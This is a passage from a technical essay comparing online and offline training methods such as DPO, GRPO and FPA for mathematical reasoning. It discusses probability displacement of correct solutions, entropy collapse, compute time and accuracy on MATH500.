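Fresh sampling does not remove gradient entanglement, since two new solutions from one policy can share as many tokens as two old ones. Lanchantin and colleagues report that the log-probabilities of chosen solutions did not fall much in their refreshed runs, and suggest that this is why the NLL term did not help. But this measurement can be misleading when the chosen solutions are new at every step. In the earlier example, a model began with ten correct solutions of probability 0.05 each and ended with one at 0.81 and nine at 0.01. A correct solution sampled at the end would usually be the one at 0.81, so the log-probability of chosen solutions would appear to rise from −3.0 to −0.2, although the other nine had lost most of their probability.

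Following the same solutions through training gives a different picture. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that GRPO often leaves correct solutions hardly more probable than before, or less probable. It calls this "lazy likelihood displacement", and counts a case whenever

log π_after(y⁺ | x) < log π_before(y⁺ | x) + ε

where ε is zero or a small positive number. If ε is positive, the definition includes small rises as well as falls, so a count of such cases would overstate how often correct solutions actually lose probability.

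*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar result for models that use tools while solving a problem. According to its theorem, the effect is stronger when the model gives the incorrect responses a low probability, which makes their tokens' gradients larger, and when correct and incorrect responses have similar internal representations. Oh and colleagues measured nearly the same conditions in offline data, so the interference affects any method that lowers the probability of incorrect solutions, whether its samples are old or new.

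This is consistent with the calculation in which online DPO and GRPO raise accuracy on average, because one correct solution can lose probability while the total for all correct solutions rises. Online training does seem to concentrate probability, though. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the entropy of the next-token distribution fell sharply in all their mathematics runs except the offline one. However, they measured entropy on the sampled solutions, which in the offline run came from the original model, so they could have missed a similar fall in the model being trained. Adding a reward for higher entropy did not reliably prevent the fall.

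Shao and colleagues saw a related effect in their GRPO model. Training raised its majority-vote accuracy over many solutions, but not the share of problems for which at least one of many solutions was correct. The model got better at favouring correct solutions it could already find, but in this case fresh data did not teach it to solve problems it could not solve before.

### What fresh data cost

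The main argument for offline training is that it takes less computing time. Oh and colleagues timed FPA against GRPO and DAPO, a later variant of GRPO (not Liu and colleagues' method, which is also called DAPO). On two H200 GPUs, FPA reached about 73 per cent on MATH500 in three hours, one for generating solutions and two for training. DAPO needed around 17 hours to reach a similar score.

The saving grows when developers have to try several settings, because they need to generate the solutions only once. Five FPA runs on the same data would take about 11 hours, compared with 85 hours for five DAPO runs of 17 hours each.

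However, this comparison favours FPA, not offline training in general. In Oh and colleagues' main results for Qwen3-4B-Base, FPA scored 74.5 per cent on MATH500, DPO 69.4 and Off-RL 66.7, so plain DPO might never have reached the target score. The time taken to reach a given score also doesn't show which method would score higher with unlimited time. A developer with little hardware may reasonably care most about speed, and a company training its best model about the final score.

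Large developers have used both online and offline methods. DeepSeek applied GRPO at scale to train its reasoning model R1, and Oh and colleagues describe online training with verifiable rewards as the dominant approach to reasoning. Olmo 3's developers built preference pairs for DPO, and LG AI Research adopted SimPER, another offline loss. Adoption doesn't show how much the offline losses improved mathematical reasoning, because a developer may value them for instruction-following or for their low cost. Training the same model with and without the offline stage would show how much they helped.

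Refreshing the data only occasionally is a practical compromise. With 100 steps between refreshes, Lanchantin and colleagues' sampling model can generate all the solutions for the interval in parallel, without waiting for each policy update. The number of solutions stays the same, but the processors are kept busier, and the benefit should be greatest for large models and long solutions, where generation takes the most time. DPO also trains on only two solutions per problem, while GRPO trains on the whole group. Lanchantin and colleagues' GRPO runs scored 55.7 per cent on MATH500 with groups of four, 58.1 with eight and 57.6 with twelve, so small groups may reduce accuracy somewhat.
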